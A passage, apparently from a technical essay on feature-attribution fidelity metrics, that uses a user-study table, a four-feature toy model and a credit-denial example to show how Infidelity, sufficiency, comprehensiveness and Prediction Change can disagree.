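| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
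| Optimized for Infidelity | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

Accuracy rose as Infidelity fell, which Yeh and colleagues take as support for the metric, but the evidence for a relationship comes entirely from the optimized explanation. Random guessing would give 16 correct answers on average, so people did no better than chance with the first three explanations, and the number of correct answers differed by only one from each of these to the next.

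Yeh and colleagues built that explanation by minimizing Infidelity for perturbations that removed the left or right half of the picture, the same halves people had to choose between. The explanation therefore gave the answer directly, and people managed to read it. The other methods had no information about where to divide the picture. A fair comparison would add up their attributions over each half, or test people on a feature that wasn't built into the perturbations.

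The perfect Infidelity score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because with two possible perturbations the test checks only two sums, one for each half. An explanation that placed the whole effect of the caption on one pixel could score 0 as well.

Larger experiments on usefulness have been less encouraging for other fidelity metrics. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that Deletion, Insertion and µFidelity, a correlation-based metric, all poorly predicted how much attributions helped people in practice. On ImageNet, none of the attribution methods improved on the baseline. Usefulness and fidelity are different qualities, so these results don't prove that the metrics fail to measure fidelity.

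### Why an attribution can be right and wrong at once

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement would remain even if every metric worked perfectly, because an attribution doesn't specify what it claims. It could be a prediction of score changes, a ranking of features or a selection of them. Even a selection could mean either that the prediction needs the selected features or that they are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues call fidelity an incompletely specified requirement because it requires the claim to be correct without specifying which claim to test.

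The example is a model with four features, each either present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2 present, 5 with only 1 and 4, 7 with only 2 and 3, and 6 with only 3 and 4. With one feature or none, it is 0.

Shanklin and colleagues compare the attributions in the first three rows on infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity here removes one random feature at a time, sufficiency keeps only the two highest-ranked features, and comprehensiveness removes those two. No further model scores are needed to add the unweighted Prediction Change area and a fourth attribution.

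| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 | 6 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 4 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 | 4 |
| (12, 2, 1, 3) | 1.5 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its Infidelity is 0. But keeping only its two highest-ranked features, 1 and 2, leaves a score of just 1, so it has the worst sufficiency in the table. The second attribution has the best sufficiency because keeping features 2 and 3 preserves the most of the score. The third has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most.

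The fourth attribution does best on Prediction Change. Its MoRF order is 1, 4, 2, 3, which produces scores of 8, 7, 0 and 0, and its LeRF order produces 18, 5, 0 and 0, so the area is 10 − 2 = 8. For the first attribution, the scores are 8, 6, 0 and 0 in MoRF order and 19, 1, 0 and 0 in LeRF order, so the area is 11 − 5 = 6. Infidelity and Prediction Change therefore rank these two attributions in opposite orders, and they still do with cubic weights.

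These reversals occur because the metrics measure the effects of different removals. Measurement error can't explain them, since the calculations involve no random sampling, every altered input is one the model accepts, and adding a feature never lowers the score.

### Different questions or unreliable metrics

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, like Tomsett and colleagues, treat disagreement between metrics as a reason to distrust them. The four-feature example weakens that inference by showing that exact metrics can disagree, but it doesn't show that the disagreements in published experiments have the same cause. Anyone could defend a badly designed metric by saying that it answers a different question, so a defender has to say what the question is and why a user would ask it.

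Some differences between Infidelity and Prediction Change arise because Infidelity tests predicted changes, while Prediction Change tests a ranking. What Infidelity measures also depends on the perturbations. Sarpong and Commey see a tension between describing the model at the input and describing it on average over the surrounding region. Two versions of Infidelity that disagree for this reason can both be valid.

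Other differences are hard to justify as differences in what the metrics measure. If an Infidelity ranking changes when the tester draws new perturbations, the metric is unreliable for that comparison. The same is true if a Prediction Change ranking depends on how the software breaks ties. Repeating the calculation with more samples or another tie-breaking rule would reveal these problems, while a disagreement that comes from measuring different things would remain. The choice of replacement value could be either kind of difference, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge for the reference input in general. A lender may have a good reason to compare an applicant with someone who was barely approved, but the choice between gray and blurred pixels is often made only for convenience.

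A credit example from their paper shows how much can depend on the question. In the United States, lenders who deny credit must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally and give (2, 2, 3, 2.5), so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had recorded the credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

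The effects of correcting one factor at a time are (4, 4, 3, 2.5). If each perturbation replaces one random factor, this attribution has an infidelity of 0, the best possible score, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2. With Shapley-weighted perturbations, the Shapley values would score better. The tester can therefore choose perturbations that suit the purpose of the notice, whether that is to help applicants find errors or to divide responsibility for the denial.

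The Prediction Change result depends on the weights. The unweighted area is 3.5 for the Shapley values and −2.5 for the one-at-a-time effects. With cubic weights, the one-at-a-time effects do better, with 0.55 against 0.01 for the Shapley values. Giving early steps more weight makes some sense if the applicant can correct only one or two factors, but the applicant's situation doesn't determine how steep the weights should be.
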